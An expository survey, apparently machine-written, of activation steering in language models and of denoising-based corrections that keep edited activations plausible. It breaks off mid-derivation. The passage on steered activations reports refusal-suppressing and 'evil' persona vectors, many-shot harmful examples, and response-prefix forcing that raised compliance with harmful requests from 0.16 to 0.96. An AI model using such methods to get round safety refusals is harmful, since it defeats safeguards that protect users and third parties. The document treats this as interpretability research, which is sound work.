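# Keeping activation edits in language models within the distribution of plausible internal states

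## Editing a model's activations, and why large edits damage its output

Activation editing changes the vectors a large language model computes while it runs, without changing its trained weights. Researchers use it to steer the output toward a topic, mood or persona, to make toxic text rarer, and to find out which internal quantities carry which information. The edits take little compute and their strength can be adjusted, but if they are too strong, the output becomes incoherent. Some recent work assumes this happens because the edited vector is no longer one the model could have computed unaided. Researchers train a second network on a very large sample of ordinary activations, then use it to move the edited vector back toward a plausible one. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) built one such network, the Generative Latent Prior, in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*.

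### Activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It generates text by repeatedly choosing a next token and adding it to the input. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta used in many steering experiments, has 32 layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, which in this model is a list of 4,096 numbers. Each layer computes an update from the token's current vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the token's vector. This running total is the *residual stream*, and its value for one token at one layer is an *activation*. The model computes its prediction from the total after the last layer.

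Since every layer works by adding to the same running total, an experimenter can add something as well, and the layers above will process the sum as they process any other input. Additive steering does just this. If h is the activation, the edited activation is

h' = h + αv

where v, the *steering vector*, is a direction that stands for some concept or behaviour, and α, the *steering strength*, sets how much of it to add. If v has length 1, α is simply the length of the added vector. Most implementations pick one layer near the middle of the stack and steer every token the model generates.

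Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, made a steering vector from just two prompts by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". Given the opening "I hate you because", the unedited model continued with an insult. With the vector added, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

### Where edits come from

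A direction computed from two words rests on little data, and much later work averages over more text. In this method, usually called DiffMean, the experimenter collects one set of texts that show the property and another set that lack it, computes the mean activation of each set at the chosen layer, and subtracts the second mean from the first. Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out, but any accidental difference between them stays in v.

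A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) finds directions without anyone choosing the concepts beforehand. It is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary (131,072 in the SAE that Luo and colleagues use for Llama 8B). Its encoder computes how strongly each feature is present, and its decoder stores each feature's direction. The features come without labels, so people or other language models name them by looking at the texts on which they are strongest. To steer with a feature, one adds its decoder direction to the activation. Anthropic's Golden Gate Claude, a May 2024 demonstration in which the model kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, worked by amplifying an SAE feature.

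Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run, rather than adding a direction to it. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts, such as one that asks which city the Eiffel Tower is in and one that asks the same about the Colosseum. They then copy the activation at one layer and token from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run and check whether the answer changes from Rome to Paris. If it does, the copied activation carried the information that decides the answer. The model did compute the patched vector, but in a different context, so whether the vector is plausible in its new place depends on how one defines plausible.

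### How researchers score a steered model

Evaluating an edit requires measuring both whether the text shows the concept and whether it is still decent text. A widely used protocol comes from *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods. A second language model scores each response 0, 1 or 2 for concept, instruct (whether it answers the request) and fluency. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out that the fluency judge doesn't see the instruction or the concept, only the response.

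The scores are separate because the judge usually overlooked a missing concept when it was prompted for a single overall rating, as long as the response followed the instruction. Without a fluency score, a model could also score well by producing incoherent fragments of on-topic words.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three scores and, like *AxBench*, combines them by the harmonic mean, 3/(1/C + 1/I + 1/F), which is set to zero if any score is zero. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. Scores of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, where an ordinary average would give 1.33, so perfect relevance can't make up for gibberish.

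Judges are expensive and their scale is coarse, so many experiments use *perplexity* instead or as well. A language model computes the probability of each token in the text given the tokens before it. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is the *negative log-likelihood*, and its exponential is the perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is usually better. In Turner and colleagues' detoxification tests, steering raised the disfluency score of OPT, an older model, from 8.9 to 13.8 and lowered its toxicity from 0.134 to 0.112. For Llama 3, disfluency rose only from 6.3 to 6.7, but toxicity also fell less.

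Damaged text usually scores badly when a language model is used to measure how predictable it is, but repetitive text can score well. Once a sentence has repeated a few times, the model gives the next repetition a high probability. Many experimenters therefore also measure the share of three-token sequences that recur.

Experimenters should compare methods by their *concept-fluency curves* rather than at a single value of α, because anything that merely weakens the edit will make the text more fluent. To do this, they sweep α from low to high, plot the average concept score against the average fluency score at each value, and check which method has the higher concept score at the same fluency.

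### How large a large edit is

A raw α means little on its own. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, tuned α separately for two models on the same tasks and chose values of 2 to 2.5 for Llama 3.1 8B and 30 to 35 for Gemma 2 2B. Most of that gap probably reflects the scale of the two models' activations. *Relative strength*, r, corrects for scale by dividing α by the length (norm) of an average activation. Luo and colleagues measured an average norm of 11.6 and varied r from 0.2 to 2.0 in their SAE experiments.

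If an activation has length 11.6 and v is a unit vector perpendicular to it, then adding 11.6r × v makes a right angle with the original. By Pythagoras, the edited activation has length 11.6 × √(1 + r²), and its angle from the original is arctan(r).

| Relative strength r | Length added (α) | Length of h' | Angle between h and h' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.32 | 11.83 | 11° |
| 1 | 11.6 | 16.40 | 45° |
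| 1.6 | 18.56 | 21.89 | 58° |

At 0.2 the vector is 2% longer and has turned slightly. At 1 it is 41% longer. At 1.6 it is nearly twice its old length, and the steering vector makes up 72% of its squared length, so what the later layers receive is mostly a constant that is the same for every token of every prompt. (The right angle is a simplification, though not a wild one: two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 1/64. Steering vectors aren't random, and if v points partly along h, the length grows more and the angle less.)

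Luo and colleagues observed that the steering vector often needs to be about as long as the activation, or longer, to have the wanted effect, so effective edits often can't stay near the top row of the table.

### What strong steering does to the text

Luo and colleagues steered Llama 8B toward positive sentiment with a DiffMean vector at r = 1.2. Given the prompt "as a young child," the model wrote "I was a very good student" three times in a row. Given the start of a sentence about newly announced government plans, it wrote "to build a new" and then a 1 followed by many groups of zeros.

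Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, tracked such a collapse while trying to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with an open model. He added the decoder direction of one Eiffel Tower feature at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and varied its strength. Low strengths had no visible effect. At around half the layer's typical activation norm, the tower began to appear in the answers, and the fluency and instruct scores dropped abruptly. At higher strengths, the output became "E E E E E …", and the concept score fell back as well.

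The range of usable coefficients was narrow and varied with the prompt. On "Who are you?", a coefficient of 8 worked well and 11 produced gibberish. On a request for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect and 11 produced a clear mention of the Eiffel Tower. At the best setting, the average scores over 400 prompts were 1.03 for concept, 1.35 for instruct and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of these averages is about 1.0, but the average of the per-response harmonic means was 0.44. This gap implies that many responses failed outright on at least one score. Simply telling the model to mention the Eiffel Tower scored 1.67.

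Other set-ups show the same trade-off. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that when steering toward seven kinds of question, the match to the target improved with α for every kind, but fluency and format deteriorated when α was large. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning baselines, on two Gemma 2 models. They found that methods with an adjustable strength generally did more collateral damage as they expressed the concept more. None of the activation-steering methods expressed the concept more than the prompting baseline without also doing more damage.

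### The proposed explanation

The usual explanation is that large edits produce activations unlike those the later layers were trained on. Training fits each layer's weights to inputs that the layers below compute from real text. These inputs presumably occupy a small part of the 4,096-dimensional space, which researchers often picture as a curved surface called the activation manifold. A strong edit moves the vector off this surface, where training did not constrain what the later layers compute. If the model then outputs a bad token, that token becomes part of the input for the next step and can cause further errors.

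The idea that large edits damage a model's output by pushing activations off the manifold is an attractive hypothesis, but many papers treat it as established. A few are more careful. *Why Steering Works* (2026) makes it an explicit assumption in its model of steering, where an activation's validity decays as stronger steering moves it further from the manifold. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) says only that fluency falls "possibly because" activations leave the manifold.

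The direct evidence is confounded because Eshraghi and colleagues switched on three safeguards together: restoring the activation's original norm, limiting its component along v, and penalising repeated tokens. Perplexity fell from roughly 82 to 30, and repetition fell to about a third of its earlier level. These results fit the hypothesis, but the repetition penalty acts on the choice of tokens and would reduce loops whatever their cause, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from better activations.

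Some findings suggest that the damage depends on more than distance from the original activation. According to *Steering at the Source* (2026), text loses coherence at lower strengths, and more steeply, when the edit amplifies a persona than when it steers toward neutral behaviour. If v is at right angles to h, adding or subtracting it produces activations of the same length and at the same angle to h, so the direction of the edit must matter as well as its size. The hypothesis could still hold if ordinary activations extend further on one side of h than on the other. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the target, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement. They interpret this as a sign that the vector carries other concepts along with the intended one. Damage of that kind could persist even when the edited activation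 looks ordinary.

A large change in behaviour also doesn't have to make the text much less fluent. On the smaller Gemma model, DiffMean raised Yang and colleagues' concept score by 0.31 and lowered fluency by 0.26. A-PSR, which learns its directions by training and adapts their strength to each token, raised the concept score by 1.31 and lowered fluency by 0.07, though it also lowered relevance to the instruction by 0.48.

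There is some reason to think that a different activation could still steer the model while damaging its output less than h + αv does. A *correction* is a further step that takes the edited activation h' and returns a replacement for it. The replacement must be plausible, meaning that the later layers can process it as they would one of the model's own activations, and it must keep the change that the edit was meant to make. A correction could trivially meet the first requirement by returning the original activation h, which removes the steering, or the second by returning h' unchanged, which keeps all of the damage.

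## What it can mean for an internal state to be plausible

A correction has to return a plausible activation, but researchers use "plausible" to mean several different things. They also use "on-manifold", "in-distribution" and "natural" more or less interchangeably, although an activation can fit one of these descriptions and not another.

### Five notions of plausibility

An activation at a given layer is *reachable* if some prompt makes the unedited model compute exactly that vector at that layer. This is a yes-or-no property, so a vector that differs from a reachable one by only a millionth can be just as unreachable as one that is far from all of them.

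An activation is *probable* if it lies where activations from a reference corpus are common, so that a density model fitted to those activations assigns it a high value. This depends on the corpus, since an activation that is ordinary in chat transcripts may be rare in web pages. A language model has a finite vocabulary and accepts prompts of limited length, so it can compute only a finite number of activations, and isolated points have no density. A density model therefore spreads each sample's probability over the surrounding space, and the modeller chooses how far.

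An activation is *near the manifold* if it is close to a lower-dimensional surface that real activations cluster around, even if few of them fall near that part of the surface. *Why Steering Works* assumes that there is a low-dimensional set M such that, for inputs the model handles stably, the activation lies within a distance ε of M with probability at least 1 − δ. Many different surfaces would satisfy this assumption, so it has little content until someone estimates M.

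An activation is *plausible in context* if it fits the text around it. Taken literally, only the unedited activation qualifies, because a given prompt produces exactly one activation at each layer and token. A useful definition has to be looser. For example, it could include any activation that could occur at this kind of word in this kind of document.

An activation is *functionally normal* if the later layers process it as they would an activation the model produced itself. Corrections are meant to achieve this, but it is hard to define precisely. Roughly, it means that the later layers use the computations they use on real text. It can't mean that the output stays the same, because steering is supposed to change the output.

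### Four hard cases

| Activation | Reachable | Probable | Near the manifold | Plausible in context | Functionally normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of a cooking text, inserted into a proof | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Uncertain |
| Ordinary length, abnormal direction | Almost surely not | No | Probably not | No | Depends on the later weights |
| Rare but real | Yes | No | Depends on how M is estimated | Yes | Usually |
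| Average of two real activations | Almost surely not | Varies | Only if M is flat there | Unclear | Not guaranteed |

The cooking activation passes every test applied to a single vector, because the model did compute that vector. But the later layers will combine it with the activations of a proof, and they may never have processed such a mixture. A correction that doesn't use the prompt could return this activation in the middle of a proof and still score perfectly on the first three notions.

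An activation can have a typical length and still point in a direction that no real activation does. Restoring the norm after an edit, one of the safeguards that Eshraghi and colleagues used, therefore corrects only the length. The direction probably matters more, because most current transformers rescale each layer's input to a standard length.

A rare but real activation might come from text in a little-used language or an unusual piece of code. A density model gives it a low score, and a correction that moves activations toward higher density would pull it toward more common ones even though nothing was wrong with it. This matters for steering, which often aims for unusual states.

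The average of two activations can have high probability density and still be atypical. Suppose that activations follow a standard Gaussian distribution in 4,096 dimensions. Nearly every sample's distance from the centre is then within a few units of 64. The average of two independent samples lies about 45 from the centre, where the density is higher by a factor of roughly e^1024, but practically no samples fall that close to the centre. If the two activations instead come from separate clusters, their average may fall in the gap between the clusters, where the density is low.

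### Why no prompt produces a steered activation

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that steered activations are almost surely unreachable. "Non-surjective" means that the map from prompts to activations doesn't cover the whole space. Their proof needs four premises:

- Each activation is a *real-analytic* function of the model's weights, which means that around any point the function equals its own Taylor series. Common activation functions such as GELU and tanh qualify. ReLU, which has a kink at zero, does not.
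- The initial weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, and training takes a finite number of gradient descent steps.
- Steering adds a multiple of one vector v at every token position. The vector is either random or a DiffMean vector from at least two prompts per set.
- For DiffMean vectors, the prompts in a contrast set don't all have the same length, and they don't all share the same token at any position.

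The first two premises come from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, in which Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely give different activations. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts that gave the same activations.

To extend this to steering, take a steered prompt at position i and any rival prompt at position k. Let r be the activation that the model computes for the steered prompt just before it adds v, and r' the rival's unedited activation. Define

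g(Θ) = ‖r' − (r + v)‖²

where Θ stands for all the model's weights. The rival reproduces the steered activation exactly when g is zero. A DiffMean vector is itself a difference of average activations, so g is real-analytic in Θ. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution almost surely misses. It is therefore enough to find a single setting of the weights at which g is positive.

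When i and k differ, Mishra and colleagues set every weight to zero except the embeddings of those two positions, P_i and P_k, which they choose to be linearly independent. The model then outputs only a code for position, and

g = ‖(1 − a)P_k − (1 + b)P_i‖²

Here a is the share of positive prompts with length k minus the share of negative prompts with that length, and b is the same difference for length i. This is zero only if every positive prompt has length k and every negative prompt has length i, which the premise about lengths rules out. Similar constructions handle the remaining cases. The result still holds after training, because Nikolaou and colleagues showed that gradient descent can't move a continuous distribution of weights onto a set of measure zero. An adversary could still choose v to match a rival's activation at one position, but the two runs would almost surely differ at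 the next.

Mishra and colleagues consider their premises about contrast sets true of all practical contrast sets. As written, the premise about shared tokens looks too strong, because prompts for chat models usually begin with the same formatting tokens. The theorem probably still holds, since the premise is used only to supply one setting with g > 0, and another setting could replace it. Another limitation is that computers store weights and activations at finite precision, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) points out when it restates the injectivity proof. "Measure zero" doesn't strictly apply to such numbers.

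Mishra and colleagues tested three chat models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters with two steering vectors, one that suppresses refusals and one that elicits an "evil" persona. For each vector, they ran SipIt on the activations from ten prompts, with and without steering. SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the prompt from unedited activations every time, but it found no match for even the first token from steered activations, for any model or prompt. A Llama model with weights rounded to 4 bits, which the theorem doesn't cover, showed the same pattern.

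They then kept the closest token at each position instead of requiring a match. This usually recovered the original prompt exactly, and running the model on the result always produced unsteered behaviour. The nearest reachable activation this search can find is therefore usually the unsteered one, so a correction that moved each edited activation to it would erase the edit.

SipIt only considers prompts of the original length, so Mishra and colleagues also put up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before the test prompt. With 32 or more, Llama 3.2 1B often stopped refusing, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. Similar behaviour can evidently come from different activations, so a behaviour may be reachable without steering even if the steered activations are not. Forcing the same model to begin its answer with "Here" raised its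 rate of compliance with harmful requests from 0.16 to 0.96, compared with 0.98 under steering.

A steered activation that no prompt can produce may still be very close to one that a prompt can. The theorem applies to a steering strength of one millionth just as it does to a strength of 1, and at one millionth the steered activation is practically the same as the one the prompt produced. Similarly, a randomly chosen real number is almost surely not rational, but there are rational numbers as close to it as one likes. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work.

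Unreachability therefore can't explain why strong steering damages text and weak steering doesn't. Reachability is also a poor target for a correction. Only finitely many vectors in the continuous space are reachable, so a denoiser that starts from continuous random noise will very probably return an unreachable vector too.

### When an implausible activation misleads an experiment

When researchers edit activations to learn how a model works, an implausible activation can lead them to a false conclusion even if the output looks right. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, examined three common interventions:

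- Mean-difference patching adds a DiffMean vector to the activation.
- SAE reconstruction replaces an activation with an SAE's approximation of it.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a transformation of the activation space so that a few of the new coordinates hold one variable of a hypothesised algorithm. The experimenter then copies those coordinates from one run into another.

They used the *earth mover's distance* to measure how far the edited activations diverged from natural ones. This is the smallest average distance that the vectors in one set must be moved to turn it into the other. For all three interventions, it was larger than the baseline distance between sets of natural activations. They don't conclude from this that the methods are invalid.

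Recombining real activations can cause divergence. Suppose that natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. Taking the first coordinate of (r, 0) and the second of (0, r), which are both in the disc, gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the origin and therefore outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that recombining points from a set always gives a point in the set only if the set contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take separately. The only convex sets that meet this condition are boxes aligned with the axes.

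Some divergence from natural activations is harmless. Let ψ be some later computation in the model. Grant and colleagues say that a vector v lies in the *behavioural null space* of ψ if ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every natural activation x under study. A simple case is a v that the next weight matrix W maps to zero, since then W(x + v) = Wx. Adding such a vector can move an activation far from any natural one without changing ψ's output. Whether this is harmless depends on what the researcher is claiming, because v may still change intermediate steps inside ψ.

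Harmful divergence activates what they call *hidden pathways*, parts of the network that are silent on natural inputs but affect the output after an edit. Their example is a tiny network with four inputs and three units:

- u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of the units is positive. Class A has two natural activations, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The class A mean minus the class B mean is δ = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

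| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, plus δ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, plus δ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Midpoint of the two A activations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding δ makes the network classify both B activations as A, as an experimenter would hope. But the first is classified as A only because of u₃, which no natural activation switches on. The experimenter would have evidence that δ captures how the network recognises A, even though the network classified the first activation using a mechanism it never normally uses.

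Grant and colleagues then move the patched activation to the nearest point in the *convex hull* of class A, the set of all weighted averages of its natural activations. The sum drops to 0, and they take this as confirmation that divergence caused the original effect. But the nearest point is the midpoint in the last row, which the network doesn't classify as A either. The test therefore can't separate the effect of removing divergence from the effect of averaging. It also shows that an average of two natural activations of the same class may not be functionally normal, so a convex hull is not a safe definition of plausibility.

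An edit can also look harmless in one context and change the output in another. Grant and colleagues call this a *dormant behavioural change*. They add a third class, C, and a context value to the same network. The patched B activation produces A when the context value is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Natural activations can't produce C at any context value below 1. An experimenter who tested only low values would see nothing wrong, and testing every context isn't feasible.

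Their remedy is the *counterfactual latent loss*, which builds plausibility into the training of DAS. Suppose that an intervention should give one variable the value u and leave another at w. The experimenter collects natural activations from inputs where the variables really have those values and averages them to get a target h_CL. With ĥ for the edited activation, the loss is

L = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h_CL)

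so it rewards closeness to the target in both position and direction. Training adds a multiple of this to the usual DAS loss, which rewards the correct output.

On a task with a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, small multiples reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the share of interventions that gave the correct output. The dataset seldom contained suitable natural activations, so Grant and colleagues generated an input for each one they needed. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on a modified version of the loss alone gave a distance of 0.007 along the relevant dimensions, compared with 0.032 for the usual DAS loss. Accuracy was above 99% for both, but training on the modified loss transferred better to classes outside the training set. Across 30 training runs, divergence explained 73% of the variance in accuracy, but these runs used different losses, so lower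 divergence may not have caused the improvement.

The method requires the experimenter to know which variables the activation encodes and to find or construct matching inputs, which is rarely possible in open-ended steering. Its target can be an average, which has the same problem as the midpoint example. Grant and colleagues also stress that a smaller divergence doesn't rule out active hidden pathways.

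### Validity as a function of steering strength

*Why Steering Works* turns the manifold picture into a formula. It posits a validity V between 0 and 1 for each activation, which never increases with distance from M. D(m) is the average validity after steering with strength m. For positive m, the paper sets

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)²/L₊)^(−p₊)

with a separate set of constants for negative m. The constant m₊ is the strength at which the steered activation crosses the manifold again, L₊ sets how far from there validity starts to fall noticeably, and p₊ sets how steeply it falls.

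To test this, *Why Steering Works* uses pairs of answers to the same question, one expressing the concept and one expressing its opposite. *Preference* is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. *Utility* rests on the sum of the two probabilities, again converted to log-odds. The paper then fits two curves as m varies:

- preference = (αm + β)D(m) + b
- utility = β'D(m) + b'

Steering raises preference through the term αm, while falling validity weakens it. Utility depends only on validity. The curves explained over 95% of the variance in most settings on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

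The probabilities and their dependence on m are measured, but the manifold, the validity function and the shape of D are all assumed. The experiment included no estimate of M or of a steered activation's distance from it. The utility curve has up to eight adjustable constants and rises and falls smoothly, so it could fit many kinds of gradual damage, whatever their cause. The paper also assumes that validity falls as steering gets stronger in either direction, but the formula peaks at m₊, so the two agree only if m₊ is zero. The close fit shows that damage grows in a regular way with steering strength, but it is weak evidence that distance from a manifold causes the damage.

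### How to measure plausibility

The *Fréchet distance* compares two sets of activations by their means μ and covariance matrices Σ:

FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Luo and colleagues compute the score on 50,000 activations, one token per document, to check how closely their prior's output resembles real activations. Even two sets of real activations differ because the samples are finite. Two such sets scored 0.22 for Llama 1B and 2.60 for Llama 8B, so the prior's score means little unless it is compared with the score between real sets from the same model.

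This measure only roughly tests whether a whole set of activations is probable. A Gaussian cloud with the right mean and covariance would score zero even if real activations formed separate clusters. Shuffling activations among prompts also leaves the score unchanged, so the measure can't detect when an activation typical of text about cooking appears in a mathematical proof. It easily detects steering, since adding αv to every activation, where v is a unit vector, gives a distance of exactly α², but this distance doesn't indicate whether the generated text will get worse.

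A density model's loss can score a single activation h. If the model computes a density p, the loss is −log p(h), so a high loss means h is improbable under the model. Grant and colleagues estimate p by placing a small Gaussian bump on each natural sample and adding the bumps up. With a few thousand samples in thousands of dimensions, this estimate mostly measures the distance from h to the nearest samples. Another score is a denoiser's error in reconstructing h from a noisy copy, which is used to measure *typicality*, or how ordinary the activation is under the prior. Both scores penalise rare but real activations.

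Grant and colleagues measure distance from the manifold with *local PCA*. They take the neighbours of a natural activation, find the directions that account for at least 95% of the variation among them, and measure how far the edited activation lies off the flat patch that these directions span. Unlike density, this measure doesn't penalise an activation for lying in a sparse part of the manifold, provided the sample contains enough neighbours to estimate the patch.

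The change in downstream loss comes closest to testing functional normality. The experimenter replaces a model's activations with reconstructions, runs the later layers, and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token of real text. Luo and colleagues do this on 2,048 web text sequences, replacing the activation of every token except special markers. The test is also sensitive to context, because an activation typical of text about cooking would normally make the next token harder to predict if it were placed in a proof. But the loss rises whether the new activation is implausible or merely carries the wrong information. The test therefore suits reconstructions, which should leave predictions unchanged, much better than steering, where a successful edit also raises the loss on text that lacks the concept.

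## How removing noise moves an activation toward plausible states

A *denoiser* is a network trained to recover clean vectors from noisy copies. To train one on activations, researchers take an ordinary activation, add random noise, and penalise the squared difference between the network's output and the original. Although training involves no edited activations, a denoiser can still correct them, because the best possible denoiser moves each input toward vectors that are common in the training data.

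### Tweedie's formula

Let x be a clean activation drawn from a density p. Its noisy copy is y = x + σε, where ε is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the noise. Many clean activations could have produced the same y. The estimate of x with the lowest expected squared error is the *posterior mean*, E[x | y], which averages these activations, weighted by how probable each one is given y.

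The noisy copies have a density of their own, which is a blurred version of p:

p_σ(y) = ∫ p(x) φ_σ(y − x) dx

Here φ_σ(u) is proportional to exp(−‖u‖²/2σ²). Its gradient with respect to y is φ_σ(y − x) times (x − y)/σ², so

∇p_σ(y) = (1/σ²) ∫ (x − y) p(x) φ_σ(y − x) dx

Now divide both sides by p_σ(y). By Bayes' rule, this turns p(x)φ_σ(y − x) into the probability density of x given y, and the integral becomes E[x | y] − y. The left side becomes ∇log p_σ(y). Rearranging gives *Tweedie's formula*:

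E[x | y] = y + σ²∇log p_σ(y)

The gradient ∇log p_σ, called the *score*, points in the direction in which the blurred density p_σ rises fastest. The best denoiser therefore steps toward more probable vectors. When σ is large, the step depends only on the broad shape of the data, because the blurring removes finer detail.

If activations vary along some direction like a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s, adding noise with standard deviation σ gives copies with variance s² + σ². For a noisy copy with coordinate y along that direction, the score is −y/(s² + σ²), and the denoiser returns y × s²/(s² + σ²). The denoiser therefore keeps most of a displacement along directions where s is much larger than σ and removes most of it where s is much smaller.

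A step toward higher density can still end at an atypical vector. With the 4,096-dimensional Gaussian from the previous section and σ = 1, a noisy copy is about 91 long, and the best denoiser halves that to about 45, well short of the usual 64. Correction methods therefore usually apply the denoiser in many small steps.

### When denoising approximates projection

If natural activations lie on a surface, *projection* can correct an edited activation by replacing it with the nearest point on the surface. A denoiser instead returns an average of points on the surface, and if the surface is curved, that average usually lies off it.

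Suppose the data are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. Projection leaves a point on the circle where it is. Given the same point, the ideal denoiser averages over the parts of the circle it could have come from, so it returns a point inside the circle. This point is 0.995 from the centre for σ = 0.1, 0.86 for σ = 0.5 and 0.45 for σ = 1. *Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds* (Hartwig, Sassen and colleagues, 2025) states that, in general, the error shrinks like σ² in the interior of a smooth surface but only like σ near its edge.

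Projection can also be ambiguous. The centre of the circle is equally close to every point on it, so it has no single nearest point. Any smooth, compact surface has a band around it, called a tubular neighbourhood, in which every point has a unique nearest point on the surface. *Landing with the Score* (Kharitenko, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves that as σ shrinks, the ideal denoiser approaches projection, and its derivative approaches projection onto the surface's tangent space. This means the denoiser keeps a small displacement along the surface and removes a small displacement away from it, which is roughly what a correction should do.

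Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising as Projection*, bound the error for three shapes of data:

| Shape of the data | What the ideal denoiser returns | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subspace | The projection, shrunk toward the mean | Gaussian density on the subspace |
| Compact convex set | A point in the set, within Cσ of the projection | Density bounded above and below; any input and any σ |
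| Smooth compact surface | A point within Cσ\|log σ\| of the projection | Density bounded above and below; small σ; input near the surface |

C is a constant that depends on the data. The bounds assume an ideal denoiser, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a learned denoiser's error must be added to them. For activations, C is unknown, and a noise level of t = 0.5 corresponds to σ = 1, which may well be too large for the last row to apply. The experiments in these papers use synthetic shapes, robot planning, control and image data, not language-model activations. Their results explain why denoising might work as a correction but don't guarantee that it will.

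The noise level also has to match how far the input is from the data. In n dimensions, noise of size σ has a length of about √n × σ. In *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective*, Permenter and Yuan (2023) call a denoiser an approximate projection if, whenever √n × σ is close to the input's distance from the data, the denoiser's error is at most a fixed fraction of that distance. They justify this for two opposite cases.

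When the noise is small and the data lie on a surface whose dimension d is much smaller than the dimension n of the activation space, nearly all of the noise is perpendicular to the surface. The point on the surface nearest the noisy vector is then very close to the original vector, and the gap between them is only about √(d/n) of the distance the noise moved the vector. Removing the noise is therefore nearly the same as projecting the noisy vector onto the surface.

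With a lot of noise, the input is so far from the data that any average of the data is about as close to it as the nearest data point. Such an average approximates a projection with small relative error, but only in a very weak sense. At a distance of 100 times the data's diameter, even the mean of all the data counts as a good approximation to the nearest point, although it keeps no information about the edit.

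Permenter and Yuan also consider a finite set of data points. If σ is small enough, the ideal denoiser returns the nearest data point. This would be a poor correction for steering, because Mishra and colleagues found that the nearest reachable activation is usually the unsteered one. An activation prior is useful only if it learns a smoother distribution than its finite set of training activations.

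### Flow matching

Luo and colleagues train their denoiser by *flow matching*, which mixes clean activations with noise instead of just adding noise. For a clean activation z_0 and a noise level t between 0 and 1,

z_t = (1 − t)z_0 + tε

At t = 0 this is the clean activation, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. As t increases, z_t moves in a straight line from z_0 to ε with a constant velocity of ε − z_0. The network û takes z_t and t as inputs and predicts this velocity. For each training example, Luo and colleagues draw a random t and a random ε, and minimise

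L = E‖û(z_t, t) − (ε − z_0)‖²

Many lines between clean activations and noise pass close to the same z_t, so the network can't recover the velocity of the line that produced it. Predicting the average velocity of these lines minimizes the squared error.

This is the same task as denoising, because z_t − t(ε − z_0) = z_0. Substituting the predicted velocity gives an estimate of the clean activation:

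ẑ_0 = z_t − t × û(z_t, t)

For an ideal network, ẑ_0 is the posterior mean in Tweedie's formula. Dividing z_t by 1 − t gives z_0 + σε with σ = t/(1 − t), so t = 0.2 corresponds to σ = 0.25, t = 0.5 to σ = 1 and t = 0.8 to σ = 4.

To generate an activation, one starts from noise at t = 1 and follows the predicted velocity backwards in small steps, known as Euler steps. A step from t to a lower level t' is

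z_t' = z_t + (t' − t) × û(z_t, t)

which can be rewritten as

z_t' = (t'/t) × z_t + (1 − t'/t) × ẑ_0

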